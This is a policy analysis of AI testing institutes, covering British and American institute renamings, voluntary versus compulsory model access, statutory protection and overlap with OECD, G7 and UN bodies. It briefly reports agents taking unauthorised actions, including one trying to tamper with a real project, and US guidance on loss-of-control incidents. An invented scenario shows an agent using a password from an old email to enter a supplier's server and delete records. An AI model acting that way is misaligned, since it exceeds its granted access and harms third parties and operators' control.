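Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, responded to the exclusion by saying that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and calling for mandatory testing. The British government has moved towards this idea, then away from it, and partly back. It was once drafting a bill to make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*. In October 2025, when a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions,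 the minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Narayan later told Reuters that the government would look at compulsory testing if it seemed likely to help. The day after the Telegraph reported the reversal, Narayan said in a speech, "We will legislate wherever necessary."

A legal duty to give testers access would work well for reluctant companies. It would cover the developers that refused in 2024, and a company that gave testers two weeks would no longer lose time to a rival that gave them none. Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the duty need not be a great burden, because most frontier developers already accepted similar principles in Seoul.

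A legal duty to test would work less well against a reluctant foreign government. Suppose British law required testing before a model went on sale in the UK. Anthropic was not selling Mythos 5.1 there, so the law would not have applied to it. The law could have applied to Fable 5.1 and let testers study the underlying model that the two products share, but only if Parliament had written the duty to cover that model as well as the product.

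The company might then face conflicting demands. If the US asked it to keep a model from British testers, it could refuse, citing its duty under British law. If the US banned the export, the company would have to break American law or stay out of the British market, and it would almost certainly stay out.

Even without a ban, reviewing a model in one country and then the other would take longer. If American officials used the full 30 days and British testers then needed the ten business days that METR had, a simultaneous launch in both countries would have to wait 44 days. The developer could launch in the US after 30 days and in the UK two weeks later, but British businesses would probably blame the institute for the delay.

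### Candour and compulsion

Defenders of voluntary access argue that companies tell testers more when the law doesn't force them to. A legal duty has to define what a company must hand over, and the company's lawyers may treat that definition as a maximum. Few laws would have listed the early safeguards and classifier data that Anthropic shared in 2025. A company that expects a regulator to read its test results also has a reason to avoid looking too hard for faults or recording them. In February 2025, the UK's technology secretary made a related promise to developers, saying that British testing was "not a barrier to market access" (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*).

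There is little direct evidence on this, since the EU's enforcement powers date only from August 2026. The depth of Anthropic's earlier cooperation supports the argument, but what happened after the August incident supports it less. Anthropic acknowledged the incident openly, which a company facing a fine might not have done, but it also paused some of the external tests that could produce such findings. It may have had good safety reasons, given that an agent had just tried to tamper with a real project, but a tester with no right to continue has to wait until the company decides to resume.

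A company can also be candid with testers without being candid with the public. METR had to let Anthropic review its summary, and readers can't tell what, if anything, the company changed. Testers who rely on voluntary access also learn the most about the companies most willing to be examined, which are not necessarily the ones with the most dangerous models.

Governments can combine the two systems, as American aviation does. Pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't use those reports to punish them, but it can still inspect and penalise airlines. The UK could similarly set a legal minimum for its institute, such as ten business days with a version of a model that has reduced safeguards, plus a right to publish the main findings. Companies could share more than this minimum on the understanding that the institute would not pass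 routine disclosures to a regulator. This would fit the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal for a dedicated regulator, if the regulator and the UK's institute stayed separate. The combination seems better than either system alone, though a company might still doubt that the separation would last.

### Access clauses between governments

An agreement between the UK and the US would address the cause of the September dispute more directly. It could let both institutes begin testing on the same day, or set a deadline for giving the model to the second institute. If the US had a 30-day review and the UK received the model on day ten, American officials would still see it first, but British testers would have 20 days, or about 14 working days, before the launch.

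The agreement could also require a government that wanted a longer delay to explain why in writing to a named official. To address American security concerns, British testers might have to use approved computers or share results only through intelligence channels.

If Brundage is right about the UK institute's capacity, American officials would in return gain a second team that could find faults they had missed, as the joint work of 2025 suggests. The UK's access would be more predictable but not guaranteed, because any such agreement would probably have an exception for national security, and the US justified the September request on similar grounds. A treaty could be harder to abandon, but its negotiators would face the same demand for an exception.

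If the Telegraph's account is right, Britain got its access back 17 days after Politico's report, without any such clause. Kenya or Singapore would probably have found it harder to persuade the White House to change its mind. The US is unlikely to offer every member early access to its companies' models, so alerts that leave out model details are a more realistic aim for the rest of the network.

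## Changes of government and the renaming of institutes

Between February 2025 and October 2026, the UK institute and the network each changed names once, and the US centre changed names twice. None of the four new names contains the word "safety". A new name can mean that a government has given an institute different work, or it can allow the same people to carry on under politicians who disliked the old name.

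| Date | Old name | New name | Official reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | UK AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute | To focus on serious risks to security and on crime |
| June 2025 | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | To support innovation while protecting national security |
| December 2025 | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | To reflect long-term priorities and the pace of AI development |
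| Between 29 September and 12 October 2026 | CAISI | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | The president's order to stop using the term "artificial intelligence" |

### The UK institute

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the British change around the time of the Munich Security Conference. He wanted the name to reflect risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a team to work with the Home Office on studying criminal misuse, and the government said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said the institute's work would not change.

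He was mostly right, as bias is the only subject the institute clearly gave up. It was already testing for cyberattacks and for dangerous chemistry and biology in 2024, and it has kept growing and publishing. It has also kept studying whether people can control AI systems that act on their own, a part of AI safety that has little to do with criminals. Examples include the unauthorised actions by agents that it reported in August 2026 and its November letter to the prime minister.

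The institute has also survived a change of governing party. The Conservatives founded it in 2023, and Labour, which took office in July 2024, renamed it and gave it more money.

### The US centre in 2025

The American change went further. Under President Joe Biden, the leading developers promised "safe, secure, and transparent development" and agreed to share details of their models with the new institute, according to an Associated Press (AP) report that ABC News carried in November 2026. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute that June. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

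The centre kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its tests for threats to national security. According to NIST, it now also assesses rival countries' AI systems for hidden backdoors and foreign influence, and works to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. It is to focus its tests on "demonstrable risks", a wording that favours dangers testers can show today over those researchers expect from later models.

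In a presentation on 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre and did not mention safety in any of them. Two were about promoting the adoption of American AI, one at home and one abroad. The others were competition with China, the secure deployment of American AI and its protection from adversaries.

The change also affected the centre's partnerships with companies. Before it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026, it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It has also agreed to support evaluations when federal agencies buy AI, according to NIST's list of AI news. This could lead suppliers to act on its results, because they have a reason to fix faults that might lose them a government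 contract.

Its output in the first half of 2026 was respectable for its size, and an institute with "safety" in its title could have published all of it. It published work on calculating the uncertainty of a test score and on monitoring AI systems after release. It also publicised assessments of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

### The network's new name

The members confirmed the network's new name in San Diego in December 2025. *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (MLex, 2025) highlighted the dropped word in its headline. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, does not explain why the word was dropped and uses it only in the network's old name. The announcement describes the change as a "re-focus", but also says members will "re-double" their existing focus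 on the science of evaluation.

One explanation is that the old name no longer fitted the members. The UK and the US had both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names, the EU's member was an office that enforces a law, and France had founded a national institute for AI evaluation and security. But Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea still had institutes with "safety" in their titles, and Australia had announced one less than two weeks before the San Diego meeting. It is unclear who proposed the new name or whether any member objected.

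The main practical change was that the UK became Network Coordinator.

### Where "Super Intelligence" came from

The US centre's present name goes back to an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026, published as the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) confirms the order's date and its purpose of replacing the term "artificial intelligence". NIST last edited its general page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), on the afternoon after the signing; the citation is dated 2017 because the page was created that year. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the centre's full new title on 12 October, so the centre probably changed its name in the two weeks after the order.

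Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the order requires agencies to use "super intelligence", or "SI", in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Earlier rules, contracts and grants are exempt, and the order otherwise applies only as far as the law allows. Trump had told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The only consultation the order cites is a poll of his social media followers, in which 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence".

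The order did not change the law. It defines SI as whatever American law already defines as AI. *AI by any other name?*, a legal analysis by Dickey published the next day, also concludes that existing legal definitions stay the same for now. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a definition for Congress. It is unclear whether he has delivered it.

No statute had fixed the centre's name, so the Commerce Department could change it without asking Congress. It is unclear whether the order required this title or the department chose it. The change goes beyond replacing one term with another, because "innovation" now comes before "standards" and the A and I in the centre's abbreviation stand for "Advancing Innovation".

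Researchers usually use "superintelligence" (SI) to mean AI that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. The order uses the term much more broadly, so that even a spam filter is SI if the law already counts it as AI. Foreign partners could easily misread the centre's title as a sign that it had stopped testing ordinary models.

American officials may also find joint documents awkward, because the other nine members still use "AI" and the term remains in the network's name. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*, report that the department, which helped to convene the network's founding meeting, told its staff to use the new term in emails, speeches and official titles but to leave legal language and historical records alone. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion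 among federal agencies*, found in December that some agencies had not switched, although Trump had called people who don't use the term "the enemy".

Of the four renamings, this one indicates the least about the centre's work. The centre's published duties are essentially those Lutnick announced in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

### The Associated Press report

In 2026 the centre's staff and publications changed much more than its duties. On 8 November the AP reported that it had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The last point comes from two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

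The administration hired a CAISI director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. According to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, the department told reporters that everyone had understood Fall's appointment to be temporary and that it expected to name a new director within weeks. More than three months later, the head of NIST was still running the centre alongside his main job.

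According to Reuters, The Information reported in October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. As early as April, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI.

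Cairncross's office reportedly asked developers to keep new models from British testers. If the account is right, that office had been helping to run the US centre, the UK institute's main partner, for about five months when the request became public. A complaint from the UK institute to the centre could have ended up with the people who had made the request.

Critics told the AP that the White House might change or play down findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh, who co-wrote the proposal for an audit clearinghouse, hoped that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would set policy. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Neither side offered an example, and the AP did not report any altered findings.

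The centre was never fully independent, although the AP called it an "independent division". It belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job is to promote American business and whose secretary answers to the president. Even so, the new arrangement removes a layer of protection. The centre's scientists used to report through a standards agency with a long tradition of publishing its measurements. If they found a serious fault in an American model just before its release, they would now report it to officials who also have to keep the US ahead of China.

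The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre. It said in a statement that Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned a report on risks from his council of science advisers, and would keep the US ahead in SI so that Americans gain from it. The statement did not explain why the centre had stopped publishing, which members of Congress had been asking since August.

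The AP's point about publication should be limited to reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, which is what Congress asked about. The centre has continued to publish advice. In October it issued NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency. In November it asked for comments by 22 February 2027 on a draft about how to measure the extra help that a model gives its users, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

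The October document sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. The last is "Share Information Publicly", although the centre has stopped sharing its own test results. The document concerns "SI control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's controls. It advises companies to watch for such actions, keep the evidence, shut the activity down, check their containment before restarting the agent, and tell the government. Loss of control is one of the central concerns of AI safety, and the centre was writing about it 16 months after dropping "safety" from its name.

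### What the network dropped and kept

The network began with three topics and has clearly kept one, the testing of models. It has published little on risk assessment since its launch, and synthetic content has disappeared from its joint work. Even under Biden, the US never joined the other founders in supporting the research agenda on synthetic content. In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had removed AI safety, the labelling of synthetic content and the tracking of its origins from the agreement it offered to the US institute's research partners.

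The network's stated purpose has also narrowed. In the 2024 mission statement, members planned to study the "risks and capabilities" of advanced AI. When the UK announced the new name a year later, it described the network as having come together to agree on ways of "measuring and evaluating the capabilities of advanced AI", and did not mention risks. The wording of the 2026 documents is closer to the later version.

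| Area of work in the 2024 mission statement | What the 2026 documents contain |
|---|---|
| Research on risks and capabilities | Shared advice on how to measure, while individual institutes publish on risks |
| Best practices and joint testing | A list of agreed points in February and a detailed guide in July, but no new joint exercise |
| Shared approaches to interpreting tests | Nothing, since the July guide leaves interpretation out |
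| Sharing with countries at all levels of development | Advice to consider several languages and cultures |

This is partly a matter of emphasis. Testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons measures a capability, but evaluators do it because of the risk. Still, members who meet to discuss measurement can go a long time without discussing what level of risk is unacceptable.

The US institute ran models in the network's pilot exercise under Biden, but there is no record of it running any in the two exercises held after Trump took office. It was not renamed CAISI until June 2025, between those two exercises, so the change of president is a better explanation for its absence than the change of name.

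The US has since taken part in work on methods, though it is unclear whether American officials attended the Seoul meeting in July 2026. It has also continued to work directly with the UK. NIST lists a joint exercise by the two institutes above its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro from April 2026, which suggests the exercise came later.

### Did the new name hollow out the network or hold it together?

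People who think the renaming weakened the network's purpose can point to the lost topics, the missing joint exercises and the disappearance of the word "risks" from the network's description of itself. An institute's name also affects what work its officials can defend. A scientist who wants to spend a month studying why agents escape their controls can easily justify it at a safety institute, but at a centre for standards and innovation, a new political appointee may ask what it has to do with the job. When one member's government narrows that member's mandate, all ten members can do less together.

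The network's new name mostly reflected changes that governments had already made, and the timing suggests the name itself was not to blame. The last joint exercise took place in July 2025, five months before the network was renamed. By then the US had stopped running models, and the UK had replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name that February.

The opposite reading is that the new name kept the US in the network. Lutnick had treated his own institute's old mission as a pretext for regulation, and his officials would probably have been uncomfortable hosting a meeting of "AI safety institutes", but they did host the meeting that confirmed the new name. Without the US, the network would have lost the source of much of its early advice.

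This reading is plausible but hard to prove. No public evidence shows that the US threatened to leave or made the new name a condition of staying. The US had remained a member for almost a year under the old name and might have stayed without the change.

The two readings are compatible. Members may have accepted a narrower purpose because the US could share it. On the evidence so far, the change of name was a small concession, and the larger loss was the end of joint testing, which had other causes. The network's planned work on agents will be a fair test. The US centre has already written advice on control incidents, which nobody could call a foreign attempt to regulate American companies. If the network adopts something similar, it will show that members can still work on the central dangers under a title that doesn't mention them. If it publishes advice on agents that leaves out loss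 of control, the critics' case will be much stronger.

### How a statute would protect an institute

The US centre has been easy to change because it rests on decisions by the Commerce Department. The commerce secretary can rename it, give it new duties or replace its leaders without a vote in Congress, but can't repeal a statute. If a law had required the centre to publish a summary of each evaluation within 90 days, for example, its silence since the summer would have been illegal. Members of Congress would have had a specific requirement to enforce, and an official under pressure to withhold a result would have had a good reason to refuse.

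A law could protect the centre's international work in the same way, by directing the centre to take part in the network and report each year on its contributions. A president who disliked the network could still send a junior official with nothing to contribute, but could not withdraw entirely unless Congress changed the law.

A statute gives weaker protection against a president determined to get round it. Congress established USAID by law as an independent agency in 1998, but the administration still closed it in 2025. A president may also be able to change the name an agency uses without changing its legal name. An executive order in September 2025, for example, allowed the Department of Defense to use "Department of War" as a secondary title. A statute also cannot easily prevent informal influence, such as a request that staff keep the White House informed.

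Congress normally authorises a programme in one law, which permits spending up to a certain level, and provides the funds separately in annual appropriations. A centre could therefore be secure in law and still be unable to pay its staff.

The House bill of June 2026 would write the centre into law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wrote it, and the House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call. The bill would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year for the financial years 2027 to 2032. That is twice what Congress provided for 2026 but less than the $27 million the administration requested for 2027.

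Obernolte called the sum "insufficient". He proposed raising it to $100 million a year and removing a limit on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, then withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported more money but did not want to delay the bill over it. Nobody on the committee voted against giving the centre a basis in law.

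A broader proposal could make it harder to pass a law for the centre. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, have drafted a framework that combines such a law with safety provisions for frontier models and a block on many state AI laws. The block would last three years, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). Combining the measures might win votes from members who care mainly about one of them, but it could also lead opponents of the block to vote against the centre.

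Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. It is unclear whether the full House has voted on Obernolte's bill since the committee approved it. If the bill does not become law before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it under new committee chairs. The unanimous vote in June suggests they could find support in both parties. But the bill would limit what Trump's own officials can do with the centre, and it would still need his signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

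Other members' institutes are vulnerable to political change to different degrees. The EU AI Office is the most secure, because the AI Act gives the Commission enforcement duties that it can't drop without new legislation. The UK institute has no founding statute. It has grown under two parties because ministers wanted it, and a later government could shrink it or change its purpose without passing a new law.

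## Overlap with OECD, G7 and UN bodies

If governments shrink their institutes or lose interest in the network, other international bodies could take over some of its work. The OECD, the G7, the United Nations and the formal standards organisations all work on AI, and most have something the network lacks, such as permanent staff or worldwide membership. But none of them tests models. They compete with the network mainly over test methods, and they duplicate one another's work more than the network's.

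### What each body produces

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, collects reports from companies on how they follow the Hiroshima code of conduct, a voluntary G7 code for developers of advanced AI. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* bases its questions on the code's 11 actions, which include assessing risks and reporting incidents. The first round, in 2025, produced 25 reports. According to Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's research site, most described risk management in general terms and gave few numbers, which made some of them hard to compare.

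In May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a simpler version of its reporting system for the G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct, with separate questions for organisations that build models and those that only use them. More than 50 organisations pledged to complete it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, the Paris transport operator and a preparatory school, but not Google, Anthropic or Meta. Google and Anthropic had pledged to join the 2025 round, and organisations can report at any time, so their absence doesn't show that they have dropped out. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* points out that the OECD lists participating companies but doesn't certify them.

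The OECD also supports the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), whose council met in New Delhi in February under co-chairs from Singapore and South Korea. GPAI (2026) lists a catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI among its projects. The OECD has also published trial indicators that compare AI with human abilities. Both projects are close to the network's work on measurement, but the catalogue helps evaluators find tools, while the network's guide explains how to run tests.

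The G7 makes political commitments. At its summit in Evian in June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined a working session with national leaders. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that the leaders agreed on "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026).

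G7 leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the risks of frontier models, and asked an existing group of cyber experts to share more information, in their *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026). The statement doesn't mention the network, although the governments of seven of the network's nine national members supported it (five as G7 members, and Kenya and South Korea as partner countries).

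The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarises research. Its 40 experts include scientists from China, India and Russia, none of which belongs to the network. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers topics from crop forecasts to child safety, but its pages on measurement describe problems the institutes already know, such as models that have memorised published answers. The panel wants evaluators to assess whole systems in use, as Singapore's institute does, but it doesn't offer a procedure, and its mandate bars it from prescribing policy. The panel's first full report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

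Governments received the panel's findings at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. More than 3,000 people attended, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The Dialogue is an annual two-day discussion, and its participants don't negotiate treaties. Its main product is the co-chairs' summary. The version published as the United Nations' *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* calls for more "coherence and complementarity among existing initiatives".

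The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) covers some of the same science as the UN panel's report, and the two came out five months apart. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel. The countries at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned the safety report as a series. More than 100 experts contributed to this edition, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser.

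Formal standards come mostly from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC. Their joint AI subcommittee, SC 42, had published 33 standards by November 2024, with an American chair and secretariat, according to ANSI's *US launches international AI safety network with global partners* (2024). National standards bodies vote on the drafts, and an ISO standard typically takes about three years to develop. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, has been working with ISO on AI testing standards, which brings ISO closer to the network's field.

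### Who does which task

| Task | The network | Other bodies | Overlap or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running tests | Members test models separately, and published three joint exercises up to July 2025 | None | No overlap |
| Setting test methods | Guidance on automated tests | ISO and IEC write standards, and the OECD catalogues tools | Overlap, likely to grow |
| Collecting company reports | No | OECD | No overlap, but nobody systematically checks the reports against tests |
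| Recording incidents | No | OECD, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and EU authorities | Several records, but no shared system for urgent warnings |
| Summarising science | Only on how to evaluate | UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report* | The clearest duplication |
| Discussing policy | Rarely | G7, Global Partnership on AI, UN Dialogue | Similar subjects, different members |
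| Negotiating policy | No | The G7 negotiates political commitments | No body sets binding limits on frontier models |

Since its joint exercises stopped, the network has focused on written guidance, where it has the most competition. If members don't test together again, it will be harder to justify having a separate international group to write guidance.

Some overlap is useful because comparing two scientific reports can reveal mistakes in either. The UN panel also covers education, culture and jobs much more broadly than a report on AI safety needs to. But a minister who wants to know about the dangers of frontier models could reasonably read either, and the same experts may have to spend time on both. Work also overlaps within the UN, whose Scientific Advisory Board had already published a brief on verifying frontier models in 2025.

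Differences in vocabulary do more harm. Participants in a workshop described in ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* noted that ISO, the US standards agency, the OECD and others already have their own terms for risks, controls and evidence. An evaluator might have to describe one fault in three ways, and readers may not realise that the descriptions refer to the same fault.

The institutes could help check company reports without new powers. Suppose a developer tells the OECD that its safeguards work in ten languages. Singapore's institute could buy an ordinary account, run the network's public prompts and publish the result beside the company's claim.

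The gap in the last row of the table is the hardest to fill. UN Secretary-General António Guterres named red lines as one of his four priorities at the Geneva Dialogue, according to IISD. But the Dialogue can't negotiate them, the panel can't prescribe them, and the network's guidance doesn't cover how to interpret a result. The G7 could agree on limits, but most of the world would have no say in them.

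### A serious incident, body by body

Suppose a French wholesaler uses an American developer's AI agent to pay invoices. The agent can't get into a Kenyan medicine supplier's server, so it finds a password in an old email, logs in and deletes the supplier's records by mistake. The supplier can't deliver for two days. (The case is invented.)

The EU AI Office probably has the strongest legal claim to an incident report. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, though lawyers could argue about whether harm in Kenya counts. Even if the office received a report, confidentiality rules might stop it from sharing the details with Kenya's institute.

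The OECD would probably record the incident, but only after journalists had written about it, because its monitor works from media reports. OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann said that the monthly average of reported incidents and hazards rose from 92 in 2022 to 324 in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact*. Wider use of AI and more press interest may explain part of the increase. If the wholesaler compensated the supplier quietly, the monitor would miss the case. The developer's next report under the Hiroshima code might explain how it handles incidents in general without mentioning this one.

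The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* proposes a standard form with 29 criteria. A government official could fill it in to make the case easier to compare with others, though countries don't have to use it. The G7's cyber expert group, which brings together financial authorities, would take more interest in an attack on a bank than in delayed medicine. The UN panel might cite the incident months later.

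The institutes are best placed to find out whether the agent would do it again. Kenya's institute could reconstruct the supplier's server, and the UK's could run the agent against it 100 times with the same old email in the agent's files. If the agent used the password in 30 runs, they would know the first case was not a one-off. But the network's rules don't require anyone to tell the institutes about the incident, or require the institutes to warn other members. Thousands of other companies might be using the same agent, with passwords in their own old emails.

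So several bodies could record the incident, but none has a clear duty to investigate it and warn other countries quickly. A missing warning could do far more harm than duplicate records, which take little effort and can even help, since the OECD and MIT databases may catch different cases.

An international channel would not fix this alone, because many governments have little to send through it. Qiao and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

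Two proposals from 2026 would fill part of the gap. An article in *G7 France*, a collection published for the Evian summit, called for a shared system for reporting incidents with AI agents in critical sectors, which could grow into a G7 early warning system. This would help G7 members such as France, but it would help Kenya only if the G7 opened the system to partners. At the Geneva Dialogue, Costa Rica proposed that countries make their incident reports compatible before the next Dialogue in May 2027, according to a United Nations transcript.

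Costa Rica also asked for multilingual evaluation methods and steps towards mutual recognition of tests. The network published work on multilingual testing in 2025, so either its results are not widely known or countries outside it want to help write the methods. Sharing the results more widely would solve only the first problem.

### How much the bodies coordinate

The G7 agreed on the Hiroshima code, and the OECD built the system through which companies report on it. This is the clearest case of one body taking over a task from another. The network has no such arrangement with either.

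In their May 2026 declaration, the G7 (2026) digital ministers promised to begin discussions that would include members of the network and the OECD, to make AI risk assessments easier to compare. The subjects include cyberattacks and chemical and biological capabilities, according to Digital Watch's *G7 agrees on the first common principles on protecting children online*. This is a good use of the network because its institutes have run such tests. It is unclear whether the discussions have begun. The US takes over the G7 presidency from France in January, so the future of the discussions will soon depend largely on the US government.

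The leaders' statement three weeks later is evidence on the other side. The leaders assigned frontier AI to finance officials and cyber experts, who already had regular meetings and clear responsibilities. They may only have wanted advice about banks, but they did not mention the network when they assigned the work in June, even though their ministers had named it as a partner in May.

Most other coordination happens through people who work on more than one project. Bengio has two roles, and the UK institute both provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and coordinates the network. This is efficient because the same staff can spot a gap in the evidence and suggest a test to fill it, but a cut to the UK institute's budget could damage both projects.

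The United Nations panel lists the network among existing forums for discussion, alongside AI summits, standards bodies and an industry group. It calls each of them "thematic, partial and ad hoc" and suggests a permanent UN platform to complement them. "Ad hoc" is a fairer criticism of the network than "thematic", because the network is thematic on purpose.

### Legitimacy, membership and speed

Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, argue that only the UN can bring together every government, the companies and the people AI affects, though they accept that the OECD and the G7 can move faster on technical standards. They note that 118 countries take no part in the main international initiatives on AI governance. The network has one African member and none from Latin America.

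The strength of this argument depends on the task. Ten institutes don't need a worldwide mandate to work out why two programs extract an answer differently, and adding 180 governments would not make their correction more accurate. But they have a poor claim to decide how much risk Nigeria or Brazil should accept from a model that people there use every day. Test methods also involve choices that aren't purely technical, such as which languages to test in and which harms to test for, and wider membership would improve that work.

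The UN has been faster than its reputation suggests. Its panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, while the network's guidance took about seven months. The panel had an easier task, because it summarised existing research and its members did not have to endorse every point. Setting up the panel took governments longer. They agreed to create it in September 2024, passed the resolution establishing it in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026. A body that needed governments' approval for each test method would probably be similarly slow.

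ISO standards are also slow to develop, but they have a status in trade law that the network's guidance lacks. World Trade Organization rules require governments to base technical regulations for products on relevant international standards, and WTO members have agreed that the bodies writing those standards should be open to every member. The network, a closed group of ten, would probably not qualify as such a body. AI that customers use online may count as a service rather than a product, in which case these rules would not cover it.

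### Merger, hosting, a UN link or a division of labour

Governments launched the Global Partnership on AI in 2020 as a separate body with a secretariat at the OECD, and in 2024 merged it with the OECD's own AI work. The partnership kept its expert centres in Paris, Montreal and Tokyo and has since admitted Malta and Saudi Arabia. The network could likewise join the partnership as a testing group, and would gain staff and a regular place on ministers' agendas.

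In return, the network would lose some focus, because the partnership's work plan also covers agriculture and tracking AI investment, and testers would compete with those subjects for attention. Kenya is not an OECD member and would need a special arrangement. A merger would not remove the veto that holds the network back, since the OECD also makes most decisions by consensus, among more governments.

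Hosting would give the network a staff while causing less disruption. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, has its secretariat at the OECD but keeps its own members and rules. The network could do the same and keep Kenya and Singapore as full members. *Safer together* warns that an intergovernmental host might slow work with industry and make it harder for developers to share models. That would be a serious problem if the host handled the models, but much less of one if it only organised meetings and kept records while each institute made its own agreements with developers.

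Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) notes that countries follow the task force's rules because being blacklisted damages their standing in financial markets. An office in Paris would not give the network a comparable way to penalize countries.

A formal link to the UN panel would take little effort. Each year the network could send the panel its publishable results, and the panel could reply with a list of unanswered questions. For example, the panel found that researchers still poorly understand how much AI could help non-state groups cause a deliberate pandemic. The institutes could design tests to narrow that uncertainty, and 163 delegations would hear about the results at the next Dialogue.

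The panel's members have promised not to take instructions from any government, so the network could supply them with evidence but not conclusions. The panel also can't deal with military uses of AI, so the link would exclude some national security work. Nor would the link bring the network money, because the panel relies on donations from Germany, Japan, Spain and a private foundation. *Safer together* advises the network to be selective about UN projects to protect its technical focus, and advises the UN to make sure that countries without institutes are also heard.

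Camelli and de Mooij go beyond a link and propose a global framework for evaluating frontier models, which the panel and regulators would develop together. The framework would include a common approach to testing, shared risk categories and thresholds for disclosure. If the panel wrote test methods from scratch, it would repeat the network's work and have no laboratory to try them in. The panel would be more useful working on the risk categories and thresholds, which the network has not worked on and which need support from many countries.

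The remaining option is a plain division of labour, with no new organisation:

- **The network** tests models and drafts methods.
- **ISO and the IEC** turn the settled methods into standards.
- **The OECD** collects company and incident reports.
- **The UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report*** summarise the science, with the UN concentrating on effects around the world and the safety report on frontier models.
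- **The G7 and the UN Dialogue** handle the politics.

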